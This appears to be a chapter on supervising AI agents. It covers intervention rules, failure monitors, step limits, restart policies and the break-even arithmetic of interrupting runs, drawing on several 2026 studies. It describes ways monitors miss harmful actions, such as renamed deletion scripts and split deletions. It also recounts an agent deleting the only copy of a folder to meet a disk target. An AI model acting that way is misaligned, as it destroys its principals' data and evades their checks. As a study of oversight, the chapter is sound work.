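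Fatigue and loss of skill need different remedies. Breaks, shifts and fewer prompts should restore supervisors who are only tired or bored, but supervisors who are losing the ability to do the work will still miss errors when rested, and they need regular practice at the task without the agent. The studies of agent supervision described here can't separate the two explanations, since they cover single sessions, one-off interviews or records in which nobody knows the right answer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend both kinds of remedy. They also suggest that organisations plant known errors in an agent's output and give a supervisor who misses them a break, a different task or retraining. An organisation that kept those results for a year, and tested the same people before and after time off, could tell whether its supervisors were tired or losing skill.

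## The parts of an intervention rule and who applies it

A supervisor who is tired, busy or out of practice shouldn't have to work out from scratch when to step in. A written intervention rule settles most of that beforehand. To be usable in those conditions, the rule needs five parts: the signal to watch, the threshold, the response, the person or program that responds, and the condition that ends the intervention.

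Suppose the engineer also has a coding agent that repairs failing software tests. A complete rule for it could read as follows.

> If the agent edits the code four times in a row and the same test still fails after each edit, the harness pauses the run before the next request to the model. It sends the engineer on duty the four edits and the error messages. She gives the agent new instructions, undoes the edits or ends the run. If the run continues, the count restarts at zero. If she has not answered within 30 minutes, the harness undoes the four edits and ends the run.

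The signal is a streak of failed repairs, and the threshold is four. The response is a pause with a message. The harness applies the pause, and the engineer decides what happens next.

It is easy to forget to specify how a pause ends. If the count didn't restart, the next failed repair would pause the agent again, and the engineer would soon be checking every edit by hand. Without the 30-minute limit, an agent that paused at six on Friday could still be occupying a test server on Monday. The rule should also specify that the agent stops when the harness sends the message. If the agent carried on, the engineer might open the message an hour later and find sixty more edits.

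Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose a more general specification in which companies move human approval out of individual applications and into one shared service, much as they once moved data into databases. The service needs rules for when to involve a person, whom to involve, what that person should do, and where to send the message.

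In their design, an agent that reaches a decision point sends the service a request containing the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and the criteria for approving the action. The service either decides automatically or finds someone with the right role and contacts them, perhaps by Slack for urgent matters and by email otherwise. The agent then collects the answer and continues.

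"When" covers both the signal and the threshold. "Where" is a useful addition to the coding rule above, because a 30-minute limit does little good if the message goes to an inbox that the engineer reads once a day. But the model has no separate element for how an intervention ends. An approval request ends when somebody answers it, but a takeover or a temporary loss of permissions can go on indefinitely unless the rule includes an end condition.

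Cheng and Cheng, who present a design but no experiment, suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate those approvals safely. This works if people read what they approve, but Anthropic's experiment with planted commands suggests that a long record of approvals may not be evidence that they did.

### What to watch

Signals for a rule fall into five broad families.

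| Signal | What it detects | What it misses | What data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of action (irreversible, external, costly) | Actions that would do serious damage if they were wrong | Harm that builds up from many permitted actions | A list of tools and commands, sorted by consequence |
| Stated confidence | Difficulties that the agent reports | Confident mistakes | Past statements of confidence, matched with outcomes |
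| Observed behaviour | Loops, repeated errors, edits without tests | One wrong action in an otherwise orderly run | Step-by-step logs of finished runs, with outcomes |
| Resource use | Runs that take far more steps, time or money than usual | Damage done quickly | A running count, and the usual cost of successful runs |
| Random or scheduled inspection | Problems that nobody wrote a rule for | Most individual errors | A person with the time and skill to recognise a mistake |

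Class of action is the only automatic signal that works well on an agent's first day, since it depends on what a command can do and not on how earlier runs went. It would have caught the deletion of export_2023. But it measures the stakes of an action, not whether the action is a mistake. Most deletions on a full test server are correct, so a rule that pauses every deletion is mostly pausing correct ones, and the engineer may stop reviewing them carefully. The rule can also miss harmful actions. A harness that looks for delete commands may miss a script called "tidy" that deletes files, and a limit of 50 gigabytes per deletion doesn't stop an agent from making ten deletions of 40 gigabytes each.

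An agent's stated confidence is easy to collect. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes words such as "stuck" and "confused" in the agent's reasoning among the candidate signals for its learning program. These words could miss a case like the disk agent, which was never stuck or confused. A threshold on numerical confidence works only if the stated confidence matches how often the agent is right. If an agent claims 90 per cent confidence in each of a hundred actions and only seventy turn out right, a rule that pauses it below 80 per cent lets all thirty errors through.

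Behaviour is harder to misreport, but it is often a weak sign that a run will fail. In *Your Agent Has a Genome*, Deng (2026) labelled every step in 347 runs of DunCrew, an agent that does everyday tasks on a user's own computer, as exploring, executing, planning or verifying. The agent succeeded in 92.5 per cent of the runs. Only one three-step pattern, plan-explore-plan, had a significantly lower success rate, and 35 of the 42 runs containing it still succeeded. A monitor that stopped every such run would have ended five successful runs for each failing one. The lower success rate could also be due to chance, because Deng compared many patterns.

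Useful patterns differ between agents. When Deng applied the same labels to 2,000 public runs of SWE-agent, which fixes software bugs, four edits in a row without a test appeared about 4.9 times in an average failing run and 0.8 times in a successful one. Failing runs were nearly twice as long, which explains some of the gap but not most of it. DunCrew didn't show this pattern at all.

An organisation that never inspects unflagged runs has no good way to tell whether a week with few flags had few failures or the monitor missed them. Random inspection can reveal missed failures, but it is slow and catches few directly. If one unflagged run in a hundred goes wrong, a supervisor has to inspect about 300 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one bad run.

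### The step limit that Deng switched off

A limit on the number of steps is about the simplest intervention rule, and it rests on the seemingly sensible assumption that an agent still working after a long time is lost. Deng included such a rule in Governor, a monitor for DunCrew that checks seven rules after each action. The step rule fired once a run reached twelve steps of any kind. When any rule fires, Governor adds a short warning to the model's next prompt, which the model can follow or ignore. After twelve exploratory actions in a row, for example, the warning is to stop exploring and change direction.

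The records contradicted the assumption behind the step rule. Runs longer than 15 steps succeeded 97.4 per cent of the time, above the average for all runs. Failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones, at 7.1 steps against 8.8. Governor also compares results with and without each rule as runs accumulate. It flagged the step rule for human review, and Deng then disabled the rule.

If the harness had enforced a hard stop at 15 steps, it would have ended 974 successful runs for every 26 failures it cut short. In this system, runs that went wrong mostly did so early, so a long run usually meant a demanding task that was going well.

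The 97.4 per cent figure comes from one agent, using one model, over eight days. Many of the long runs had also received other warnings from Governor, so it isn't quite the success rate of runs left alone. In the SWE-agent data, the relationship between run length and success reverses: solved problems took an average of 16.0 steps and unsolved ones 30.1. A high step count can therefore accompany either success or failure, so whoever sets the limit needs outcomes from the same agent doing the same sort of work.

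It is less clear that Governor's other rules help. After Deng switched Governor on, the success rate rose from 88.1 to 94.3 per cent and token use (the amount of text the model processes) fell by 44 per cent. But Deng didn't randomly assign runs to use Governor, and the tasks may have changed. Runs that received a warning succeeded 96.4 per cent of the time, against 86.8 per cent for runs that didn't. This difference can't show that the warnings helped, since the runs without one averaged only 5.6 steps and many of their failures came before any rule could fire.

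### Learning a rule from finished runs

An organisation can have a program derive an intervention rule from past runs instead of guessing one and correcting it later. Chen and colleagues do this with a method that produces rules an engineer can read and disagree with. They start with yes-or-no facts about a run so far, such as "the latest tool call failed" or "the agent has taken this exact action before". The program joins facts with "and" to make conditions, then joins conditions with "or" to make a monitor. For example, a monitor might fire whenever two tool calls in a row fail, or when the agent repeats an action and it fails again.

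To choose among the possible combinations, the program needs finished runs labeled by whether they needed intervention. It looks for a monitor that fires on a large share of the steps in runs that needed intervention and a small share in the others. There are far too many combinations to try, so it makes small changes to a candidate, such as adding a fact or deleting a condition, and keeps the best version it finds.

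A single firing doesn't trigger the intervention. The evidence has to build up, and the arithmetic is that of a gambler who bets at each step that the monitor will fire. The gambler starts with a stake of 1, which after *t* steps has become

$$E_t=\prod_{s=1}^{t}\frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}}$$

Here $X_s$ is 1 if the monitor fires at step *s* and 0 if it doesn't, $p_0$ is a reference level for how often it fires on runs that need no help, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. The intervention happens when $E_t$ reaches $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha$ = 0.01, $E_t$ must grow from 1 to 100. If the monitor's average chance of firing stays at or below $p_0$, the probability that $E_t$ ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent.

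In their experiment, $p_0$ was 0.78 and $\lambda$ about 0.328. The stake therefore rose by about 6.5 per cent at each step where the monitor fired and fell by 23 per cent at each step where it stayed silent, enough to cancel the gain from roughly four firings. Even if the monitor fired at every step, the stake would need 73 steps to reach 100. A rule like this suits long, futile runs, but it can't act in time to stop an agent from deleting a folder at step 9.

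The experiment used a small language model, Ministral 3 8B, on 300 software bugs from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The program learned from 180 runs and produced a monitor with seven conditions, which Chen and colleagues tested on the other 120. Without it, 98 of those runs failed and 22 succeeded. The monitor stopped 29 of the failing runs and 3 of the successful ones, which lowered the cost by saving about 34 per cent of the tokens. The number of solved bugs fell from 22 to 19, although the success rate rose from 18.3 per cent of all runs to 21.6 per cent of those the monitor let finish.

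The method guarantees a limit on how often the monitor interrupts a run that would have succeeded, and a similar limit on how often it misses a run that needed intervention. Both limits hold with a chosen level of confidence, given the particular runs used for training, and they depend on two assumptions. New runs of each kind must statistically resemble the old ones, so a new model or a different sort of repository can void the guarantee. The learned monitor must also behave much the same if a few of its training runs change.

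The ceiling can also be high. With only 34 successful runs in the training set, the simplest version of the formula gives a false-intervention ceiling of about 35 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, even if the learned monitor is perfectly stable. The observed rate was lower, at 3 in 22, but 22 runs are too few to estimate the true rate precisely.

The guarantee doesn't cover whether the intervention does any good. In the experiment, a run "needed" intervention if it failed when left alone. Some of those runs might have succeeded with help, and the model probably couldn't have completed others even with help, but they all carry the same label. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after the alarm goes off. Chen and colleagues suggest several responses, including ending the run, handing the task to a stronger model, and requiring the agent to try something different. The ceilings are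 the same for all of them, although ending a run can't rescue it and a stronger model might fix the bug. They acknowledge in an appendix that the effect of the chosen action is "application dependent". Anyone choosing a threshold therefore also needs to know how the response affects good and bad runs, which the method doesn't address.

### Do people and programs step in at different times?

In the coding rule, the harness detects the problem and a person decides what to do. An organisation could instead give both tasks to a language model that reads the run and decides when to intervene. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models behave in roughly this role, although the task was tutoring.

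In one experiment, a small language model acted as a student trying to solve brain teasers. Twenty-five people acted as teachers, each on six puzzles. They revealed the student's reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a written message. Four larger language models did the same. People intervened in 74 per cent of trials, on average about three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. The models intervened in 94 per cent, about a quarter of the way through. Telling the models to intervene only if truly necessary didn't change this overall pattern.

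The student would have solved six of the 30 puzzles alone. On those six, people interrupted 37 per cent of the time and models 72 per cent. On the other 24, which the student would have failed, people stepped in about 83 per cent of the time and models nearly always, assuming the trials were spread evenly over the puzzles. People therefore made fewer needless interventions but missed more of the failures, which is the usual trade-off of a higher threshold for intervening.

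Another 25 people read all of the student's reasoning before deciding whether to interrupt, and the models received the full reasoning plus a verdict on the answer. The models never interrupted on puzzles the student had solved, but people still did so 40 per cent of the time, sometimes to praise the student and sometimes to correct a bad step in reaching the right answer. They were teaching, so they had reasons to interrupt other than preventing failure.

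The same difference limits what the experiment can tell us about supervising agents. Waiting can benefit a student, who may learn from the struggle, and a wrong answer to a riddle does no harm. An agent that deletes the wrong folder a third of the way through a run does the damage before a typical human teacher in this study would have spoken. The comparison also covers only when and how people stepped in, not whether their later interventions led to more correct answers. Still, it gives some reason to expect that a language model used as a monitor will intervene early and often unless it has good information about how the run will end.

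### The case for setting limits beforehand

Both people and monitors react to something the agent has done or is about to do. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that reacting is not enough, and that people must do part of their overseeing before the agent starts. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader.

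1. The agent is useful because it works for long stretches without asking.
2. If she reviews every action, she loses that benefit.
3. If she reviews only overall patterns, she will learn of some harms too late, because no single action reveals them.
4. She can recognise such a pattern as harmful only by comparing it with her broader aims and commitments, and the agent can respect those only if it has them in a usable form before it acts.
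5. So she must set out aims, limits and conditions for calling her in advance, and revise them after inspecting what the agent did.

Cases like this one justify the third step. Over a week, the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Most are with students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader considers mentoring one of her main duties and would have objected to this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

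The second step holds only if she reviews everything. She could approve every attachment that leaves the research group and let the agent handle the rest, which would leave it almost as useful. Baum and colleagues can accept this, because they want limits set in advance to supplement reactive oversight rather than replace it. The third step is also weaker than it looks. A program that counted declined meetings by type of sender could raise an alarm on Wednesday, well before a weekly review. But someone would have to decide to count student meetings, which requires knowing that mentoring matters. So the argument depends mostly on the fourth step, and it seems right to measure any run against stated aims.

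People often find out what they care about only when something violates it, so Baum and colleagues propose a written statement that the overseer keeps improving, rather than a complete list. This "normative agenda" contains the purposes of the work, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the considerations it should weigh when the boundaries don't settle a case, and the triggers for calling a human. An intervention rule like the one for the coding agent is one of those triggers. But revising the agenda helps only with later runs, so it can't undo the disclosure if the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to six people before the overseer thinks to forbid it.

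They also argue that an agenda counts as oversight only if changing it would change the agent's behaviour, which is easy to check. For example, the research leader could add a line giving students priority and test whether the agent then declines fewer of their meetings. If its behaviour doesn't change, the agenda only records her intentions. The argument is philosophical and includes no data on how well people write such limits or how reliably current agents follow them.

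### Does a supervisor who follows a rule add anything?

Once a rule specifies the signal, the threshold and the response, a program can apply it faster than a person and at any hour. A supervisor who only executes the rule adds delay, can get bored and may make mistakes. A program should therefore apply rules such as a spending cap or a limit on failed tests.

The usual reply is that people are there for the cases the rule doesn't cover. Baum and colleagues give philosophical grounds for thinking that such cases will always turn up. The email agent is allowed to decline unsolicited media requests, but that permission doesn't seem to apply when a long-standing collaborator writes as a journalist. The research leader can add that exception, but there will be others she hasn't thought of. The same fact can also support different actions in different circumstances. The size of export_2023 is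 a good reason to delete it if a second copy exists, but a good reason to be careful if none does. Baum and colleagues treat it as a working assumption that such cases will always turn up, and accept that experience with many deployments might produce stable general rules, at least for one kind of work.

However, a rule that doesn't cover a case also doesn't alert anyone to it. The agent declines the collaborator's request, no alarm goes off, and the research leader never gets to judge the case. Her judgement helps only if something brings the case to her, such as a broad trigger for unfamiliar situations or a random inspection. An organisation that justifies human supervisors by their judgement, but shows them only the alarms from narrow rules, wastes most of that judgement.

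Even a fairly complete rule leaves work that requires judgment. After the coding agent's fourth failure, someone has to look at the edits and decide whether the agent needs a hint or should give up. Someone has to interpret the rule's terms, for example whether a deletion is "irreversible" when last night's backup contains the folder. Someone also has to notice when the rule itself is bad. Governor's statistics revealed the problem with the step limit, but a person reviewed the finding before the rule was removed.

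Discretion also carries risk, because a supervisor who may dismiss any alarm will sometimes dismiss one because the agent's explanation reads well. One compromise is to let the supervisor stop a run at any time but require a written reason or a second person's approval to continue past an alarm. This suits most software work, where a needless stop wastes some time but a wrong continuation may destroy a folder. It suits a database migration poorly, because stopping halfway can itself corrupt the data.

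## When an intervention does more good than harm

Interrupting an agent that is doing well can make it fail, so an intervention rule has to save more runs than it spoils. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with an automated monitor and no human supervisor. The monitor was a small language model that read each run in progress and estimated the chance of failure. When the estimate passed 0.6, a program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and warned the agent that it might be about to fail.

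The monitor predicted failure well. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it scored the step from the failing run higher about 94 per cent of the time. But switching it on lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points.

Two test questions show that an intervention can help or hurt. The first was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, immediately, but the monitor intervened. The agent then started searching, which triggered more interventions, and it ran out of steps without answering. The second was which show a presenter had hosted from 1962 to 1999. The agent would have guessed *Saturday Night Live*, but after the monitor intervened, it researched the question and found the right answer, *The Late Late Show*.

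### Counting saved and spoiled runs

Vasudev and colleagues run the same tasks with the monitor off and with it on to find out which effect is larger. Their pilot used 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores. The counts below are reconstructed to fit the percentages they report, assuming the agent tried each task three times.

| | Succeeds with the monitor on | Fails with the monitor on |
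|---|---|---|
| Succeeds alone | 7 | 9 |
| Fails alone | 16 | 118 |

Without intervention, the agent fails in 134 of 150 runs, so the baseline failure rate *p* is about 0.89. The monitor saves 16 of those 134 runs, so the recovery rate *r* is about 0.12. It also causes failures in 9 of the 16 runs that would have succeeded, so the disruption rate *d* is about 0.56.

In general, a share *p* of all runs would fail, and the rule saves a fraction *r* of them. The remaining 1 − *p* would succeed, and the rule spoils a fraction *d* of those. The change in the success rate is therefore

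$$\Delta = p\,r-(1-p)\,d$$

This is positive when *pr* is larger than (1 − *p*)*d*. Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so intervention helps only when

$$p>\frac{d}{r+d}$$

With the pilot's figures, the break-even failure rate is 0.56 ÷ (0.12 + 0.56), or about 0.82. The agent's failure rate is higher, at 0.89, so the monitor should help. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, or about 4.5 percentage points (4.7 using the unrounded counts in the table). On the full set of 202 tasks, the measured gain was 2.8 points.

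The monitor helped because there were so few good runs to spoil. It spoiled more than half of them and saved only about one bad run in eight. With the same *r* and *d*, an agent that fails 30 per cent of the time would lose about 36 points.

An organisation could make the same comparison with a human supervisor by running each task once with the agent alone and once with a person watching, then counting the saved and spoiled runs. The two rates would cover everything the supervisor does, including missing problems. This works in a test environment, but live work such as a database migration can't be run twice. For live work, the organisation could supervise a random selection of runs and compare their success rate with that of the unsupervised runs. That would show the net change but not *r* and *d* separately.

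### How the rates can mislead

Both *r* and *d* depend on when the monitor fires as well as on how the agent responds, because they describe whole runs. Suppose a monitor fires on 80 per cent of the runs that would fail and 20 per cent of those that would succeed. If intervening saves 30 per cent of the failing runs it reaches and spoils 25 per cent of the successful runs it reaches, then *r* is 0.24, *d* is 0.05 and the break-even failure rate is about 17 per cent.

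If a lower threshold makes the monitor fire on 95 per cent of failing runs and 60 per cent of good ones, and the response works as well as before, *r* rises to 0.285, *d* rises to 0.15 and the break-even rate doubles to about 34 per cent. An agent that fails a quarter of the time would gain about 2 points with the old threshold and lose about 4 with the new one.

Changing a monitor's threshold can change both d and r, so anyone who changes it needs to measure both rates again. Vasudev and colleagues write that adjusting the threshold "does not change the underlying d/r of the mechanism", but their own calculation for an ideal monitor shows otherwise. A monitor that intervenes only in runs that would fail has a disruption rate of zero, and they estimate that it would raise one agent's score on a question-answering test by 7.7 points. The real monitor lowered that score by at least 2.3 points.

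A separate problem is that Vasudev and colleagues use "d/r" in two senses. In their results, it compares counts, so d/r < 1 means that the monitor saved more runs than it spoiled. In their practical advice, it compares rates, and when it exceeds 1 they recommend running a task several times and keeping the best result instead of intervening.

In the paper's pilot, the monitor spoiled 9 runs and saved 16, so it helped. But the ratio of the disruption rate to the recovery rate was 0.56 ÷ 0.12, or about 4.7, so a reader who followed the paper's advice would have switched the monitor off. A ratio above 1 means only that the break-even failure rate is above 50 per cent. The paper also reports 7.3 disruptions per recovery for MiniMax-M2.1, the agent that lost about 26 points, although its table of totals lists 62 disruptions and 61 recoveries.

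Running a task twice and keeping the better result isn't always possible. It does no harm with a trivia question, but if the task is to email a customer, the customer receives both emails.

Chance can also inflate both rates. Suppose an agent succeeds 70 per cent of the time on every task, independently on each attempt, and the intervention does nothing. Then 70 per cent of the runs that failed the first time will succeed the second time, giving *r* = 0.7, and 30 per cent of those that succeeded will fail, giving *d* = 0.3. The net change is still correctly zero, but the rates are meaningless for an agent with a different failure rate. Comparing two sets of runs without any intervention would show how much of *r* and *d* is noise.

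The counts are enough to decide whether a rule has helped. *AgentTether* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses and repairs failed runs, and tests whether automated warnings during the repair attempt add anything. On banking tasks that the agent had initially failed, 13 repair attempts succeeded only with the warnings and 3 succeeded only without them. The net gain was one task in retail and zero in airline. Working only on tasks the agent had already failed probably helped, because it left few good runs to spoil.

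### The decision at a single alarm

An organisation can use a break-even failure rate to decide whether to switch a rule on. When an alarm appears for one particular run, the engineer's decision depends instead on *q*, the chance that this run will fail if she leaves it alone.

*q* can be well below 1 even after a visible error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors in recorded runs of agents that use websites and desktop applications. Language models marked the errors and three researchers checked every one. The agents fixed 725 of the errors without help, typically within two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, though one recovery took 78 steps. A human supervisor who needs a minute to read the log will often find that the agent has already corrected itself. Even when they fixed every error, though, agents completed only 60 per cent of the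 tasks, compared with 21 per cent when they fixed none. Nobody intervened in these runs, so they help to estimate *q* but can't show what an intervention would have done.

Once the engineer has an estimate of *q*, she can adapt a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970 for classification programs that may decline to answer. The program declines when the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from declining. In a two-class example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), declining counts as 0.2 of an error, so the program should answer only when its answer has more than an 80 per cent chance of being correct.

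Chow's rule assumes that declining has a fixed cost. Intervening in a run is less predictable, because it may fail to save a bad run or may spoil a good one. The following extension allows for both. It is a derivation for this purpose, not a published or tested result. Besides *q*, it needs five quantities:

- ρ, the chance that intervening saves a run that would otherwise fail
- δ, the chance that intervening spoils a run that would otherwise succeed
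- *L*, the loss that a saved run avoids
- *K*, the loss when a good run is spoiled
- *c*, the cost of the supervisor's attention

The expected benefit of intervening is *q*ρ*L*, and the expected cost is (1 − *q*)δ*K* + *c*. Intervening is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to

$$q>\frac{\delta K+c}{\rho L+\delta K}$$

If we ignore the attention an intervention takes and the two losses are equal, the threshold becomes δ/(ρ + δ). This resembles the break-even condition for whole runs, but ρ and δ apply only to runs in which the alarm has gone off, so they don't depend on how often it goes off. If intervening always saves a bad run and never harms a good one, the threshold is *c*/*L*, which is again Chow's rule.

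Consider the coding agent that has failed the same test four times. Suppose a failed run adds an hour to the engineer's own work, whether or not her advice caused the failure. Suppose also that her advice saves 30 per cent of runs that would otherwise fail and derails 10 per cent of those that would otherwise succeed, and that reading the message takes 5 minutes. She should step in if the run's probability of failing without her advice is above about 46 per cent, which is (0.1 × 60 + 5) ÷ (0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 60), with times in minutes.

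If she is in the middle of other work and each interruption takes 20 minutes of her time, the threshold exceeds 100 per cent. She should then leave the run alone even if it is certain to fail, because her advice saves only 18 minutes on average. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes a similar limit for classifiers, which should never decline to make a prediction if the penalty for declining is higher than the expected penalty for guessing at random.

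### Two runs with the same risk

Many monitors use only *q*, raising an alarm when the estimated chance of failure is high. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested how much this leaves out. They replayed ALFWorld runs to the same point and tried every option from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, or quitting. Because each option starts from an identical situation, this method removes most of the noise in comparing separate runs.

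Among situations with an estimated failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best choice in 46 per cent and quitting in 48 per cent. The agent was likely to fail in both groups, but in the second, rescuing the task would have taken the expert too much effort to justify the call. In the formula, *q* was high throughout while ρ varied. Better-calibrated risk estimates wouldn't solve this, because they would still give the same score to situations that need different responses.

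Zhang and colleagues trained a controller on the results of interventions instead of on failures alone. In a live test on 300 new tasks, it handed 35 per cent to a stronger language model, and the success rate was 45 per cent. A controller that used the failure score handed over 48 per cent, and the success rate was 37 per cent. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40 per cent. The controllers could also quit after any step, so the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better handovers rather than better decisions to quit. The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer.

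This is probably the closest of these experiments to a human taking over, but the stronger model started work immediately. A person called in from another task first has to find out what the agent has done, which raises *c*, and she may miss some chances to save the run while she reads.

The estimates can also be wrong. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. An engineer with only rough estimates of *q* and ρ has the same problem, and she can expect the errors to differ between kinds of task.

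### When the response is to start again

Restarting is a useful special case because ρ and δ both depend only on *s*, the chance that a fresh attempt succeeds with the remaining time or money. If the new attempt doesn't depend on the old one, a restart saves a failing run with probability ρ = *s* and spoils a good one with probability δ = 1 − *s*. If the losses are equal and we ignore the demand on their attention, the engineer should restart when *q* is greater than 1 − *s*, that is, when the current attempt is more likely to fail than a new one.

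Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, use this to show how little a monitor's accuracy reveals. Suppose half of all attempts would fail, and a monitor correctly identifies 90 per cent of failures and 90 per cent of successes. Restarting after every alarm changes the success rate by

$$0.5\times0.9\times s-0.5\times0.1\times(1-s)=0.5s-0.05$$

The monitor lowers the success rate by 5 points if a fresh attempt never succeeds, but raises it by 35 points if a fresh attempt succeeds 80 per cent of the time.

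Jain and Vedam also examined 194 attempts by a coding agent on 19 bugs in SymPy, a mathematics library. The rule they studied most closely used a fixed cutoff instead of a learned monitor. If the agent hadn't fixed the bug after 16 calls to the language model, the program would abandon the attempt and use the remaining 14 calls for a new one. They estimated the effect by recombining recorded attempts, without running the restarts live.

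With GPT-5.6 Luna, the rule appeared to raise success on the first seven bugs from 82.86 to 85.14 per cent. The whole gain came from one attempt that was still unfinished after 16 calls, on a bug that the other four attempts had fixed quickly. With a DeepSeek model, success on the same bugs fell from 68.57 to 26.29 per cent. Luna usually finished within 12 calls, but many of DeepSeek's successful attempts needed more than 20, so the rule repeatedly stopped attempts that would have worked.

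On 12 further bugs, the rule didn't help Luna at all, and over all 19 its estimated effect was −0.21 points. Jain and Vedam also compared restarting with continuing on individual bugs at different points in a run, but none of the 103 comparisons had enough data to show with confidence which was better. With only five attempts per bug, this result is weak evidence about restarts in general. They also cite another group's trained monitor that did improve results, although its fresh attempts could reuse earlier edits.

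One intervention, tested live, shows how an organisation that tracked only format errors could mistake their disappearance for a complete success. On four hard bugs, the agent tended to start sending malformed replies. After three in a row, a program cleared the conversation but kept the agent's edits. This reset cut the number of attempts that ended in format errors from 18 of 20 to none of 20. But the agent fixed the bug in none of the 20 attempts with the reset, compared with one of the 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57 per cent.

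The restart results apply fairly directly to human supervisors, because a clean restart has the same effect whoever orders it. An engineer who restarted the DeepSeek agent after 16 calls would do as much harm as an automatic restart at the same point. She might be better at choosing which attempts to abandon, but Jain and Vedam's data can't show whether people are better at this.

### Alarms that cost more than they save

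A bad intervention is harder to undo with robots, because stopping the robot can leave a task half finished. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) studied monitors for two robot control models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Working entirely in simulation, they saved the full state of each of 1,562 runs at short intervals, then restarted from those points 128,340 times to try different responses.

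One response was to let the robot continue. Another was a fixed manoeuvre in which the arm froze, sometimes lowered and released what it was holding, and then drew back before carrying on. For one model, only 14 of 66 failed runs contained a point from which continuing had a good chance of success, defined as one half. Allowing the manoeuvre as well raised this to 34, so whether a run can be recovered depends partly on the help available. But on a deliberately weakened version of the same model, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable runs from 51 of 87 to 41.

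The monitors passed 61 of 75 checks on five standard measures of detection and timing. They passed none of the 15 checks that tested whether acting on their alarms was better than never intervening, given the downsides of stopping the robot and resetting the task each time. Many of these 90 checks reuse the same monitors and test sets, so they are not separate experiments.

The detection scores were inflated partly because every failed run in the study ended by running out of time. A score based only on a run's length could separate failures from successes perfectly without measuring anything the robot had done wrong.

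Stopping a robot's run can do more harm than good even when the monitor catches most failures. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues count one reset as one unit and a typical successful run as a tenth of a unit. Their simplest monitor raises an alarm when the robot arm hasn't moved much for a while. It caught 88 per cent of one model's failures, on average at step 133 of 220, so stopping a failing run saved 87 steps, or about 0.09 units. Stopping a good run lost about 1.24 units, because the robot had to reset and begin again. One false alarm cancelled the savings from about 14 caught failures, and the monitor caught only about two failures for each false alarm.

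This monitor would break even only if it raised false alarms on no more than 1.01 per cent of good runs. Its threshold was set to aim for 5 per cent, and the rate on new runs was 7.25 per cent. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step could raise false alarms on only about 3 per cent of good runs before doing more harm than good.

When an alarm triggered the gentler scripted manoeuvre instead of a reset, the excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, depending on the monitor. Even so, results on the two main test sets did not show that any monitor was better than never intervening. The exceptions came from the weakened robots, which failed more often. One learned monitor beat never intervening in three of the six tests on these robots, as we would expect from the break-even condition.

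The design can show whether an intervention could still have saved the run when an alarm went off, which also matters for a human supervisor. If neither continuing nor the manoeuvre could save the run, an operator limited to those two responses couldn't save it either. But a person in the room might pick up the dropped block and put it back, which the script can't do. The experiment also leaves out the time that person would need to notice the alarm and decide what to do.

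### When rare harm matters more than success

The result depends heavily on the fact that the robots' failures wasted time but didn't break anything. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried several weights for time but none for damage. With every weight they tried, the simplest monitor did worse than never intervening on one main test set. If one failure in ten broke equipment, and each breakage counted as much as 100 resets, stopping failures early could justify many false alarms. Similarly, Vasudev and colleagues counted wrong answers and unfinished chores, and Jain and Vedam counted bugs that stayed unfixed, so none of these studies is good evidence against interventions meant to prevent serious harm.

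Counting successful tasks can reward harmful actions. The disk agent got usage below its 70 per cent target only by deleting export_2023, the only copy of that folder. If a supervisor had stopped the deletion, the run would have failed, and the two-by-two table would have counted the intervention as a disruption.

The formula for a single alarm handles this case better, because *L* can include the value of the folder. Suppose rebuilding the data would take 200 hours, or 12,000 minutes. A pause delays a correct deletion by 10 minutes, so δ is 1 and *K* is 10. The engineer takes 5 minutes to check for a second copy, and she catches a mistaken deletion 90 per cent of the time. The threshold is then 15 ÷ (0.9 × 12,000 + 10), or about 0.14 per cent. She should pause the agent if there is a one in 700 chance that the deletion is wrong, whereas her threshold for the failed software test was 46 per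 cent.

Completing tasks and preventing losses can conflict within a single set of runs. Suppose that in 1,000 runs an agent passes 900, but two of those passes destroy data that takes 200 hours each to rebuild. A rule that pauses every large deletion prevents both losses, but it also causes 45 good runs to miss their deadline because nobody answers in time, and each takes an hour to redo. The rule lowers the pass rate by almost 5 points, so an organisation that tuned the threshold to maximise completed tasks would switch it off, even though it saves about 400 hours of work and adds about 45.

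A very low threshold for everything wouldn't work either, because ρ depends on how carefully people respond. The more harmless actions the engineer has to check, the more likely she is to approve a harmful one. If she recognised bad deletions only as often as Anthropic's testers rejected the planted command (13.6 per cent), the threshold for pausing the agent would rise from about 1 in 700 to about 1 in 110.

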